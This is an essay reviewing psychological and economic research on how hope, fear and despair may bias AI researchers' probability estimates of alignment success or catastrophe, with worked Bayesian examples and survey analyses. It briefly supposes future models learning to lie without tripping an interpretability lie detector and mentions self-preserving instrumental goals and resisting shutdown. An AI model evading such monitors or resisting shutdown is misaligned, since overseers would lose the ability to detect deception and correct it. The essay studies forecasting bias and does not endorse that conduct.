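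Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) and Burton and colleagues (2022) dispute this interpretation. As Engelmann and colleagues summarise the criticism, ordinary Bayesian updating could produce the same results. One difficulty is that a person can have good reasons to think their risk is below average. Suppose Ann and Ben both learn that 30% of people get a certain disease. Ann had put her own risk at 40% because she thought that was the average, so she lowers it to 30%. Ben had put his at 20% because nobody in his family has had the disease. He already knew the average was 30%, so he stays at 20%. An experimenter who looked only at their own-risk estimates would record that each began with a 10-point error, and that Ann fully corrected hers after good news while Ben ignored bad news, even though neither of them reasoned wishfully.

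*How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* addresses this difficulty by also using people's estimates of how common each misfortune is. It calculates errors and classifies news as good or bad using each kind of estimate. This would show that Ben had received no news. But comparing how much people change their estimates could still be misleading. Suppose two people correctly believe that their odds of getting the disease are half the average odds. One thought the average risk was 40%, the other thought it was 20%, and both now learn that it is 30%. By Bayes' rule, the first should lower her estimate of her own risk by 7.4 percentage points, while the second should raise hers by only 6.5. A small difference in favour of good news can therefore appear without any bias.

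Experiments with money don't settle the dispute. According to Engelmann and colleagues, Barron (2021) found no difference in how people responded to good and bad news when they revised their estimates of their chances of winning a prize. Other researchers have found that people give more weight to good news than to bad when it concerns themselves, such as their own ability, though later studies have had mixed results. A researcher who gets bad news about a method she invented wants alignment to succeed and also wants to have been right, so if she discounts the news, pride could be the reason. Comparing how she treats failures of her own method with how she treats equally discouraging failures of someone else's could help show whether it is.

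### Deciding when to stop

The people in the enzyme experiment who repeated an unwelcome test could have learned from the extra result, but only if they also counted the first one. Suppose a sound AI model passes a safety test 90% of the time, a flawed one passes it 30% of the time, and runs are independent. A researcher who thinks her model is equally likely to be sound or flawed runs the test, and the model fails. She suspects a glitch and repeats the test, and the model passes.

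A sound model would fail and then pass 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9), and a flawed one 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). Together, the two results should lower her credence that the model is sound from 50% to 30%. If she dismisses the failure as a glitch and counts only the pass, her credence rises to 75%. There may have been a glitch, but if she would never have looked for one after a pass, she is removing bad results by a rule that keeps the good ones.

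Stopping after good news need not bias a researcher's estimate if she gives proper weight to everything she has seen. Before reading another paper, she should expect it, averaged over what it might say, to leave her credence unchanged. If she stops because she feels encouraged, the expected increases and decreases in her credence from the papers she skips therefore balance out. This no longer holds when she knows which way the unread evidence points. Pettit's hopeful person, who asks a friend to keep discouraging facts to himself, knows that the withheld facts are discouraging. A researcher who skips a paper called "Why our method failed" is in the same position.

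Her audience may be misled even if she isn't. If she publishes as soon as the results look good, readers who don't know why she stopped may assume she had planned to run exactly that many tests. They can still weigh the results correctly, but only if she reports all of them, including the early failures.

### Imagining how success could happen

Hopeful people may picture success often because it is pleasant. When they also picture the events leading up to it, those events become easier to remember, and earlier research found that imagining how an outcome could happen makes people judge it more likely. Krizan and Windschitl call this the repeated simulation account. An anxious person may picture failure just as often, and the same process would then lower her estimate of success.

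Suppose a researcher spends a month thinking through a plan in which moderately capable AI systems help align their more capable successors. She can now describe the tasks they would do, the checks on their work and the point at which people would take over. Her picture of failure may be no more detailed than "something goes wrong". The plan now seems more plausible to her, although each detail she adds makes that exact story less probable, because one more thing has to happen.

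Wanting an outcome can also make people think mainly about one side of a comparison. Krizan and Windschitl think this is why people misjudged their teammate's chances in the trivia contest. People gave more weight to the teammate's knowledge than to the opponent's, even though both players faced the same easy or hard category. Alignment's success also depends on how progress in safety research compares with progress in AI capabilities. A hopeful researcher who thinks mostly about safety research could be too optimistic when it is going well and too pessimistic when it is going badly.

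Estimates of long plans are especially sensitive to these effects because the errors multiply. Suppose alignment will succeed only if researchers have enough time, find a method that works on current models, extend it to far more capable ones, detect the cases where it fails, persuade the leading developers to use it, and keep it working after release. If each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all six is 26%. At 85% each, it is 38%. Few people could explain why a step deserves 80% rather than 85%, but using the higher figure for every step adds more than 11 percentage points to the estimate.

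The same thing happens if the six steps lead to catastrophe. Hope would then lower the probability of each step, and lowering each from 80% to 75% would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 26% to 18%. Mistakes unrelated to hope accumulate too. If alignment could succeed by a route that skips one of the six steps, multiplying all six gives too low a probability of success, and slightly hopeful estimates for each step might happen to correct it.

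### Settling on a number

After weighing the evidence, a researcher may have a range, say 35% to 55%, but have to give one figure. Hope could determine which figure she picks, much as it affected the students' hunches about cards.

A forecaster might also choose a high probability of success because she expects optimism to be useful. Krizan and Windschitl describe a 1998 review in which Armor and Taylor argued that unrealistically positive expectations help people plan, persist and cope with failure. They found that such expectations are most common when outcomes are distant, ambiguous and under a person's control. Alignment is distant and ambiguous, and researchers have some control over it. But people can also choose a low figure to protect themselves from disappointment, which is useful even when they can't influence the outcome.

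A researcher who hopes for alignment success could judge the evidence fairly, arrive at 40%, and then raise the figure to 50%. It is unclear what happens to her original estimate. If she still believes 40%, she has misreported her credence, and hope hasn't distorted it. She could also decide that she wants to believe 50% and go back to look for reasons. Krizan and Windschitl say current methods can't easily distinguish these possibilities.

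### Trading accuracy for pleasant anticipation

Economists usually explain why people are too optimistic, even though false beliefs lead to bad decisions, by saying that people enjoy expecting good things. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, assume that people hold whatever beliefs would make them happiest on average over their lives, counting both the pleasure of anticipation and the harm from worse decisions.

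On this assumption, people should usually be at least slightly too optimistic. Someone with accurate beliefs already makes the best decision available to her, so a very small error changes her decision only slightly and does her almost no harm. For small errors, doubling the error roughly doubles the pleasure of optimism but quadruples the harm, so a little optimism is worth having but a large amount isn't.

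Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, derive a simple formula for how far beliefs will move. Let s be a possible outcome, here either success or failure, and define four quantities:

- p(s) is the probability an unbiased observer would give the outcome.
- q(s) is the probability the person ends up believing.
- u(s) is how good the outcome would be for her (its utility).
- θ is how hard it is for her to believe anything other than p. (Caplin and Leahy use θ for how easy it is, so their θ is 1 divided by this one.)

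She ends up with the beliefs that make the following quantity as large as possible:

sum of [q(s) × u(s)] − θ × sum of [q(s) × ln(q(s) / p(s))]

The first sum is her pleasure in looking forward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her beliefs and the observer's, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ more. It represents the difficulty of maintaining a belief that experience contradicts.

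Her probabilities have to add up to 1, so she can raise one only by lowering another. At the best choice, she can't gain by moving a little more probability from failure to success or back again. This is true only when u(s) − θ × ln(q(s)/p(s)) has the same value for every outcome. Solving for q(s) gives

q(s) is proportional to p(s) × exp(u(s)/θ)

and with only two outcomes, this becomes

log-odds of q = log-odds of p + [u(success) − u(failure)] / θ

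Wanting success thus adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, as evidence would. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, derives the same formula from different assumptions and points out that it has the same form as Bayes' rule, with desire in place of evidence. He also allows the added amount to be negative, which describes a pessimist.

The same addition changes some probabilities much more than others. In the earlier example, discounting three unfavourable results added about 0.61 to the researcher's log-odds. Adding this amount at other starting points gives these results:

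| Without hope | With hope | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | +0.8 |
| 10% | 17.0% | +7.0 |
| 40% | 55.1% | +15.1 |
| 50% | 64.8% | +14.8 |
| 90% | 94.3% | +4.3 |
| 99% | 99.5% | +0.5 |

For a small addition, the change is roughly the addition multiplied by p × (1 − p). That product is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%, so the change is largest near the middle. (The exact peak is a little below 50%, at about 42% in this example.) The NFL fans' predictions were likewise most biased in even games, although guessing could also explain that. But small changes in percentage points can matter, since moving from 99% to about 99.5% almost halves the estimated risk of failure.

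### What follows if desire acts like evidence

A desire that acts like evidence can make unrelated events seem connected. Mayraz gives the example of a company pursuing two research approaches at once. If one fails, an optimist becomes more confident that the other will work, even if the two are unrelated.

Suppose two independent approaches to alignment each have a 50% chance of working, and only one needs to work. The four possible combinations of results are equally likely. Suppose also that wanting success leads a researcher to double the weight she gives each of the three combinations in which at least one approach works. She then gives the second approach a 57% chance of working. When she learns that the first has failed, only two combinations remain, and her estimate for the second rises to 67%. Her estimate that at least one approach will work falls from 86% to 67%, but it should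 fall from 75% to 50%.

Caplin and Leahy show how biased beliefs could lead someone to put off a task. Doing it now costs 1. If she waits, she has an even chance of being free later, when it would cost 0.5, or busy, when it would eventually cost 2. Waiting therefore costs 1.25 on average, and she should do the task now. But with θ equal to 1, the formula raises her estimate of the chance of being free from 50% to 82%. Waiting then seems to cost only 0.77, so she waits. A laboratory could similarly postpone a difficult safety evaluation if its managers overestimated how much easier it would be next year.

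Economists disagree about whether high stakes reduce bias. In models like Brunnermeier and Parker's, bias shrinks as mistakes become more harmful to the person making them, so the head of a laboratory deciding whether to release a dangerous model should be less biased than an employee who wants success just as much but has no decision to make. Mayraz thinks bias depends on how much people want the outcome and how uncertain they are, not on how much harm a mistake would do. On his view, higher stakes help only if they lead people to gather information that reduces their uncertainty.

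In the pattern-recognition experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, larger bonuses for accuracy reduced wishful errors only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. In the other experiments, bonuses up to 200 times larger made people take longer to answer but left them just as prone to wishful errors. This fits Mayraz's view better than a trade-off between pleasure and the harm from mistakes. But increasing the amount people could lose made them more anxious without significantly increasing their wishful errors, whereas the formula implies that those errors should have increased. Mayraz also had experimental evidence from people who predicted prices that would affect their earnings, but Engelmann and colleagues report that a later team failed to replicate it and found pessimism instead.

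The formula also gives implausible results for very large stakes. If the added log-odds grew in proportion to desire, and wanting to win a few dollars noticeably shifted people's estimates of a bet, then wanting to survive a threat to their lives would make them nearly certain that they would. Yet some AI researchers who badly want to survive put the probability of human extinction at 50% or more. Either the effect of desire levels off, or their desire lowers their estimates of survival, or it has little effect on them. The formula is useful for calculating the effect of a given bias, but not for measuring how biased an alignment researcher is.

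### Can wishful thinking follow Bayes' rule?

Someone can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach a wishful conclusion if she starts with the wrong likelihood ratio. In a second version of Caplin and Leahy's theory, a person interprets each new piece of evidence too favourably and then updates on it without error, rather than choosing her final belief directly. If two people with different starting beliefs see the same evidence, each may become more confident of what they already thought.

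Hope can affect how much a forecaster updates on an encouraging interpretability result. Suppose researchers find a pattern inside a model that reliably shows when it is lying. A hopeful reader might think this finding is three times as probable if alignment will succeed as if it will fail, and raise her probability of success from 40% to 67%. A more cautious reader might suspect that later models would learn to lie without producing the pattern. She would expect to see this result in many of the futures where alignment fails, so she might use a ratio of 1.2 and move from 40% to only 44%. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about what failure would look like at this stage, and no experiment on today's models can fully resolve that.

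*Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2024) argues that wishful thinkers may be responding to extra evidence. People who adopt a goal begin to have feelings about whatever helps or hinders it. According to the theory, an event that feels better or worse than expected gives a person private information that systematically favours the conclusion that suits her goal. Two groups with the same starting beliefs and opposite goals can therefore see the same public evidence, follow Bayes' rule and reach opposite conclusions.

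Melnikoff and Strohminger report support from five studies. In *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, Borghi and Shankar (2025) fully reproduced the results of the first two after rewriting part of the analysis code. The findings of the first three held up when they put back participants who had failed attention checks. They couldn't check the fourth because its data and code were missing, and they could reproduce only part of the fifth. This is moderately reassuring about the analysis, but it isn't a replication with new participants.

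Even if the theory is right, a wishful thinker's conclusion may still be inaccurate. Suppose a researcher feels relief when she reads about the lie-detecting pattern. If she would feel the same relief whether or not alignment was going to succeed, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave her credence unchanged. She can treat it as evidence and still follow Bayes' rule only if she mistakenly thinks relief is more likely when alignment is going to succeed. By the same-evidence test, this is distortion, because without the hope she would have had no relief to misread.

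Some feelings carry information. An experienced engineer may feel uneasy about a test result because it resembles an old failure that she can't quite recall, and she would be right to lower her estimate a little. To learn whether such feelings deserve any weight, she would need to write them down before the results came in and see how often they were right. She could do this for next month's experiments, but not for whether alignment succeeds.

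## Can fear and despair distort estimates too?

A researcher who gives up hope may become frightened or sad rather than neutral, and the same-evidence test applies to those feelings too. Fear doesn't always make people more pessimistic. In experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people who faced an electric shock tended to misread the warning as harmless. But psychologists have also looked for cases where bad outcomes or bad moods make people expect the worst.

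### Do worse outcomes seem more likely?

Very bad events are usually rarer than mildly bad ones, and the news covers them more. People might therefore misjudge the chances of a plane crash and a delayed flight differently even if severity itself has no effect on their estimates. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) avoided this problem by showing everyone the same picture and changing only the story that went with it.

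The picture was a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree. In one story the yellow trees bore sour apples, and in the other they bore fatally poisonous ones. People estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose a tree at random. The right answer was the share of yellow cells, but there were too many cells to count quickly.

People who had read about poison gave higher estimates. The difference, calculated from the reported statistics, was about 5 percentage points in the first experiment and about 3 in each of two repeats, one of which used different colours and proportions.

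People also made a larger error that had nothing to do with poison. When fewer than 5% of the trees were bad, even those who had read about sour apples rather than poisonous ones put the chance of a bad tree at 13% on average. People often overestimate small probabilities, so a forecaster who says 13% when the evidence supports 4% may not be frightened.

Fear doesn't explain the effect of the poison very well either. In another experiment, everyone read about poisonous apples. Some people read that the farmer wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which might hurt his daughter. Others read that he could do nothing more to keep her out of the orchard. People are usually more afraid when they lack control, so fear should have raised estimates more in the second group. Instead, the first group's estimates were about 3 points higher on average. The groups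 didn't differ when nearly all the trees were poisonous.

Harris and colleagues then changed the story to debris falling from Royal Air Force training flights. When the air force was still choosing a site and had asked for an estimate, people thought debris was more likely to hit dry ground when that ground was a crowded town than when it was wasteland. When the air force had no other site, the severity of the outcome made no detectable difference to their estimates. This support is weaker than it sounds because the general test of whether control over the site changed the effect of severity was not statistically significant, although a narrower test of the exact pattern the researchers had predicted was significant.

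Their explanation is that people allow for the consequences of being wrong. The psychologist Elke Weber argued in 1994 that estimates reflect the different consequences of guessing too high and guessing too low. If the farmer guesses too low, his daughter may die, but if he guesses too high, he may put up a fence he doesn't need. When nobody can act on an estimate, neither mistake has consequences.

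Suppose a researcher thinks the right probability of catastrophe is between 10% and 30%, with every value equally plausible. Her best single estimate is 20%. But if she also thinks each point too low does three times as much harm as each point too high, an estimate of 25% minimises the expected harm. Raising it another point would gain nothing, because she would have a three-in-four chance of adding one unit of harm and a one-in-four chance of avoiding three.

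This caution is fine if she applies it once, when deciding what to do. But if she publishes 25% as her credence, a government that also allows for how terrible a catastrophe would be will count its severity twice. It isn't clear whether the people in the orchard experiments believed the higher figures they reported. If they didn't, those figures wouldn't count as distortion.

Alignment researchers are in the kind of situation where the effect appeared, because they think people can still influence the outcome and often expect their estimates to affect policy. They may also feel the opposite pressure, since a low figure is easier to defend in public.

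If the explanation is right, people with more power to act should inflate risks more. *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates* (De Molière, 2015) reports four studies in which powerful people gave higher probabilities to negative events and powerless people did not. On this evidence, the head of a laboratory might overstate the risk of releasing a model more than a junior employee would. But the head also has commercial reasons to understate it, which the participants in these studies did not have.

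### Bracing for bad news

People also tend to become less optimistic as they get closer to learning how something turned out. *Is Optimism Always Best?* (Sweeny, Carroll and Shepperd, 2006) reviews studies of this change, which psychologists call bracing. In one, students were pessimistic about an exam moments before they received their grades. In another, final-year college students were too optimistic about their starting salaries four months before graduating, but realistic two weeks before. Students in earlier years, who weren't about to look for jobs, didn't change their predictions.

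These studies mostly compare a person's predictions at different times, so a fall in optimism may make a prediction more accurate. The final-year students had been to interviews and heard what their friends were earning, and they may have thought harder about their predictions once they had to defend them. Those would have been good reasons to lower their estimates.

Sweeny and colleagues also give reasons for lowering expectations that are unrelated to new evidence. People may expect less to avoid disappointment, or because worrying pushes them to prepare. Some feel that predicting success would jinx it. A woman who finds a lump in her breast may assume it is cancer so that a diagnosis won't catch her off guard. That assumption could be very useful if it gets her to a doctor sooner, but it could still be a distorted estimate. People may also treat anxiety as a sign that things will go badly,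 though anxiety tends to grow as the news approaches whether or not the news is bad.

An optimistic temperament seems to offer little protection against becoming gloomy at the last moment. Sweeny and Angelica Falkenstein ran nine studies, summarised by the British Psychological Society, on whether optimists brace less than pessimists. Some participants were law graduates waiting for their bar exam results. Sweeny told Mojgan Sherkat of the University of California, Riverside, that the two groups did not differ in their tendency to brace in any of the studies.

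People brace more when an outcome is important, when they can easily imagine something worse, and when they can't control what happens. This last condition seems to contradict the orchard experiments, where estimates of harm were higher when someone could still prevent it. But the two groups had different reasons to be pessimistic. A high estimate could help the farmer avoid a fatal mistake, while it could only protect the feelings of a student whose exam was over. An alignment researcher could have both reasons at different times. For example, she might overstate a risk while a laboratory is deciding whether to release a model, then expect the worst once it is out.

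Bracing could make researchers more pessimistic as powerful AI starts to seem closer, even if they learn nothing new about alignment. But there is reason to doubt that this would last. Sweeny told Vice that bracing suits the final moments before people learn their fate, and that bracing for too long can get them down. She was talking about people's fears for 2017, when events would unfold over months or years with no single moment of truth. Most estimates of alignment success also concern events without a single moment of truth. Researchers do have smaller ones, such as getting the results of a safety test, and someone who gives her overall estimate the day before the results arrive may give a lower one than usual.

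### Sadness, anger and arousal

A gloomy mood may make some bad outcomes seem more likely without affecting estimates of others as much. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) compared sadness with anger. Sadness mainly raised people's estimates of sad events, and anger mainly raised their estimates of events that would make them angry. People seemed to use the emotion itself as information about the world, which explained the results better than the idea that sad people simply remember more sad things.

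The same failure of alignment can be either kind of event. A researcher who imagines her children losing their future is picturing something sad, and one who imagines an executive ignoring warnings to beat a competitor is picturing something infuriating. If the effect carries over, a sad researcher and an angry one could both give high estimates of catastrophe while expecting it to happen in different ways. Asking about "catastrophe" in general could hide the difference. (In the survey by Lu and colleagues, more fearful people were more pessimistic, though fear may not have been the cause.)

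DeSteno and colleagues also found that the bias could reverse when the source of the emotion was obvious and people tried harder to be accurate. A researcher who knows that a frightening film has upset her might therefore correct too far and give a lower probability of catastrophe than if she had never seen it.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argued more broadly that when people have a stake in an outcome, thinking about it arouses them, and they mistake this arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. If so, both very good and very bad outcomes should seem more probable than neutral ones. Someone might put the chance of alignment succeeding at 70% while thinking about success, then put the chance of it failing at 45% while thinking about failure, because hope inflated the first estimate and fear the second. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

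Vosgerau reported four supporting studies, including one with football fans, and concluded that pessimism might be as common as optimism. But De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, repeated the original methods, tested the idea in new ways, and could not reproduce Vosgerau's results. The combined evidence favoured no effect. In related experiments, de Molière measured people's arousal from electrical changes in their skin and found no sign that they were mistaking arousal for likelihood.

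Harris had already proposed the competing explanation based on the consequences of mistakes, so a replication by researchers with no theory to defend would be useful. Still, these failures are a good reason not to assume that strong feelings raise people's probability estimates for whatever they are thinking about.

Fear can also change what people do without changing their estimates. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that very frightened people neglect probability and exaggerate the benefits of measures against the danger. A frightened person might therefore quit her job to campaign against AI whether she thought the chance of catastrophe was 2% or 40%. Sunstein and Zeckhauser consider many such responses overreactions because most terrible events are very unlikely. That argument doesn't show whether she is overreacting, because people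 disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### Do depressed people see more clearly?

Psychologists have tested whether depressed people judge reality more accurately than other people do, a claim known as depressive realism. If they do, sadness might correct any excess optimism caused by hope. *Depressive realism* (2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found a very small overall difference in favor of depressed people (d = −0.07).

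This effect is small. If people's bias towards optimism had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a d of −0.07 would be a difference of about 1 point. A randomly chosen depressed person would be less optimistic than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 52% of the time.

Both groups were too optimistic on average, but people who were depressed or had depressive symptoms were somewhat less so. Their bias was 0.14, compared with 0.29 among the others.

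The difference was also smaller in studies that could compare people's judgments with an objective standard (−0.03) than in studies that could not (−0.15). Studies without such a standard can show that depressed people are gloomier, but not that they are more accurate. The results also varied by task, from −0.09 to 0.14, so the difference was reversed on some tasks.

Even if low mood did reduce optimism, it would improve a forecast only when the forecast was too optimistic. Suppose sadness takes 5 points off a researcher's estimate of alignment success, whatever the evidence. Her estimate is now exactly right if it would otherwise have been 5 points too high, but 10 points too low if it would otherwise have been 5 points too low. She can't tell from how sad she is which of these has happened.

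Despair about AI also differs from depression, since a researcher can lose hope for alignment and still enjoy the rest of her life. The studies of depression therefore give only indirect evidence about how losing this one hope affects someone's estimates.

### Reasons to hold on to a high p(doom)

Forecasters can want a gloomy estimate to be right without wanting the outcome it describes. People who think alignment will probably fail often add that they would be hugely relieved to be wrong. Violet Hour, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that being wrong could mean either that alignment succeeds or that the estimate itself was mistaken, and that these people may welcome only the first.

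Suppose a researcher has said for years that there is an 80% chance of catastrophe. Then an unexpected discovery makes AI systems much easier to align. She can lower her estimate and still believe that 80% was reasonable at the time. Suppose instead that a critic finds a mistake in her original argument that she could have noticed years ago. She should lower her estimate here too, but now she has to admit that she reasoned badly. Violet Hour thinks this is especially painful for people who pride themselves on careful thinking.

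A pessimist who revises her estimate may hurt her pride, and she might also have to conclude that her projects were less worthwhile than she had believed, or that her community has been less effective. If most of her friends share her estimate, loyalty to them gives her another reason to keep it. A reply to Violet Hour adds that some people have tied their identity, reputation or career to a pessimistic view. It suggests that they may consciously prefer a good outcome while their emotions favour the belief they have already defended in public.

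Pessimists have a strong answer to the charge that fear distorts their estimates. If they are right, they and their families may die, so they have an obvious reason to hope they are wrong. Many of them also like technology and expect that AI which reliably did what people wanted would cure diseases and save a great many lives. They would love to say that it is safe to go ahead, which could tempt them to overrate any argument for safety. On this view, pessimists reached their conclusion despite wanting it to be false.

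These motives needn't cancel out, because they apply to different evidence. A researcher who wants to live has a reason to welcome any good news about alignment, but her wish to have reasoned well gives her a reason to resist only the good news that exposes an old mistake. She might be too impressed by a new safety technique and too dismissive of a critic. An optimist who has publicly called the risk negligible also has a reputation to protect, and would find it easier to blame a surprising new danger for the error than to admit that an old warning was sound.

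All of these are arguments about what might influence people rather than measurements of what does. Violet Hour explicitly doesn't claim that pessimists make more reasoning errors than optimists, and acknowledges that people have many incentives to believe more optimistic conclusions. A researcher may have a motive to say 80%, but that doesn't show she would give a different number without it. Her arguments could be sound even if she would hate to give them up.

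## Do AI researchers who cultivate hope report lower risk?

No published study seems to compare how hopeful AI researchers are with the risk they report. Their estimates vary enough that hope could play a part. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,321 researchers estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly lasting disempowerment, and their answers ranged from 0% to 100% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

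The large surveys mostly ask researchers what they expect. In 2022, AI Impacts had machine learning researchers divide 100% among five possible outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace (2023) reports in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect* that the median respondent put 5% on the worst outcome, and that the share who gave it at least 50% had risen from 3% to 9% in six years. A respondent who put 60% on the best outcome is an optimist by definition, but her answer doesn't show how hopeful she is. Comparing that 60% with her estimate of the worst outcome would also be circular, because the five numbers must add up to 100% and putting more on good outcomes leaves less for bad ones.

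### Optimistic leaders in a worried field

The company AE Studio has come closest to collecting the right data. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. Respondents completed personality questionnaires that included statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist". They then rated their agreement with claims about alignment research.

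About 18% of the respondents (some 22 people) led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and some of them were extremely optimistic. Berg and colleagues suggest that good leaders are motivated by a genuine belief that their work is likely to turn out very well. But as they point out, the survey statements were about optimism in general, and a generally optimistic leader may still think that alignment will probably fail. Optimistic people may also be more willing to start organisations, and running a successful one may make people more optimistic.

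Respondents generally didn't think alignment research was on track to solve the problem, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Yet they were more optimistic about making significant progress before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives than they expected their colleagues to be. These answers are consistent, because significant progress may not be enough to solve the problem. But a study that measured confidence by asking about significant progress could classify many people as optimists who would look like pessimists if asked whether the field was on track.

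Berg and colleagues don't report whether people with optimistic temperaments gave more favourable answers about alignment. They trained a simple classifier that predicted people's positions from their personality traits and moral values better than chance. The best predictor of support for a pause was how much a person valued liberty. So temperament and values together seem somewhat connected with views about alignment, but this doesn't show that optimism is part of the connection.

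Anyone could check, because AE Studio has released the anonymised answers in its *alignment survey dashboard*. With about 125 people, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25 and would often miss a smaller one. Some correlations would also appear by chance. If someone made 100 comparisons between unrelated answers, about five would look statistically significant. Chance may explain the correlation of 0.19 (p = 0.03) that Berg and colleagues highlight between preferring money sooner and supporting theoretical research. A researcher testing the effect of optimism should therefore decide which answers to compare before looking at the data. Even then, she would have agreement ratings rather than probability estimates, and a measure of general temperament rather than of hope about alignment, which someone can work at without being naturally optimistic.

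It is also unclear how well the sample represents the field. One reader expected that established researchers would ignore a survey from a little-known company, leaving mostly junior people. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. That makes the sample more relevant, but most respondents were under 30.

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano report that members of the American public who were more agreeable, less neurotic and less lonely tended to have more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. This fits the idea that people's general mood affects what they think of AI. But a favourable view is not a probability estimate, and mood may influence people who have rarely thought about the question more than those who have studied it for years.

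### Knowing the arguments

A researcher may think catastrophe is unlikely because she has never come across the main arguments that it is likely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, to test how well they knew those arguments. He found most of the people he invited through papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Respondents rated their familiarity with several concepts and their agreement with nine statements, but gave no probabilities.

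About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Far fewer knew the ideas behind that concern, such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

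The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23. Only 15% of experts who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

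These differences may come largely from a handful of people. Field reports average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) by profession:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

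Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or ten people at most. They disagreed that the risks are overstated about 1.7 points more strongly than everyone else. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence 2.3 points higher on its five-point scale, and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3, these differences would be enough to produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated within each profession. The result could then mean only that safety researchers are more familiar with their field's terms and more worried about the risks they study.

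A correlation between hope and risk estimates is hard to interpret, because knowing the arguments for AI risk can affect both. Suppose that half of a group of 100 AI researchers know the arguments well and give an average p(doom) of 30%, while the other half don't and give an average of 5%. Knowing the arguments is discouraging, so only 15 of the first 50 feel hopeful, compared with 35 of the second 50. Suppose also that hope has no effect on anyone's estimate. The hopeful researchers will still give an average of 12.5% and the others 22.5%, and someone analyzing a survey that didn't ask what the researchers knew could mistake the 10-point difference for wishful thinking.

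Comparing researchers who know equally much would control for differences in knowledge, but it could also hide a real distortion. Some hopeful researchers may know little because they avoided discouraging papers to protect their hope. By the same-evidence test, their low estimates are distorted, and adjusting for knowledge would remove the difference that reveals the distortion. We would need to know whether the hope or the ignorance came first to decide whether to adjust.

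What people are familiar with also matters. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, Americans who were more at ease with technology had more favourable views of AI, whereas the experts who knew more safety concepts were more worried. Much of what people read about instrumental convergence is by writers who are worried about AI, so an expert who knows the term has probably read that side's best arguments but may not have read the best replies.

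Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people can also disagree after long exposure to the same arguments. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts gave much higher estimates of extinction risk from AI than forecasters with excellent records on other questions. The two groups had incentives to persuade each other, but they had not converged after months of debate and millions of words.

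Field also asked his participants when humanity should build AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average rating of 3.4, while those who wanted it never to be built gave 1.8. The preferred date was more closely related to views about risk than almost anything else he measured was. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern if people who want a technology persuade themselves that it is safe. But anyone who believes they can always turn an AI off has less reason to delay building one, so the belief could equally explain the preference. Someone who objects to AGI for other reasons might also welcome the conclusion that nobody could control it.

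### Hopeful people with high estimates

In January 2023 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, published the essay "Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI". A reader asked him to also list the truths he had left out because they didn't encourage hope. He replied that he hadn't written the essay that way and didn't mean to imply that the situation was good. He regarded hope as an attitude to the facts rather than a claim about them. A p(doom) of about 0.9 seemed more credible to him than one of about 0.1, and he found it credible that the chance of human extinction in his lifetime was as high as 95%.

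It would be wrong to record his credence as 90%. He also guessed that the risk might be about 80% if nobody attempted alignment, though he hadn't thought hard about that figure. If the attempts help at all, his estimate of the actual risk should be lower than that. An estimate below 80% but nearer to 90% than to 10% could be anywhere between 50% and 80%.

*Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment*, a post, similarly combines hope with high risk. It accepts that a chance of doom of up to 95% is defensible if things continue as they are, and objects only to certainty, partly because research progress is so hard to predict. Both writers are arguing against near-certainty, which is easy to confuse with arguing for a low estimate. A reader who moves from 99% to 80% because of such an essay has changed her mind a great deal (about 3.2 in log-odds), but she still expects a catastrophe.

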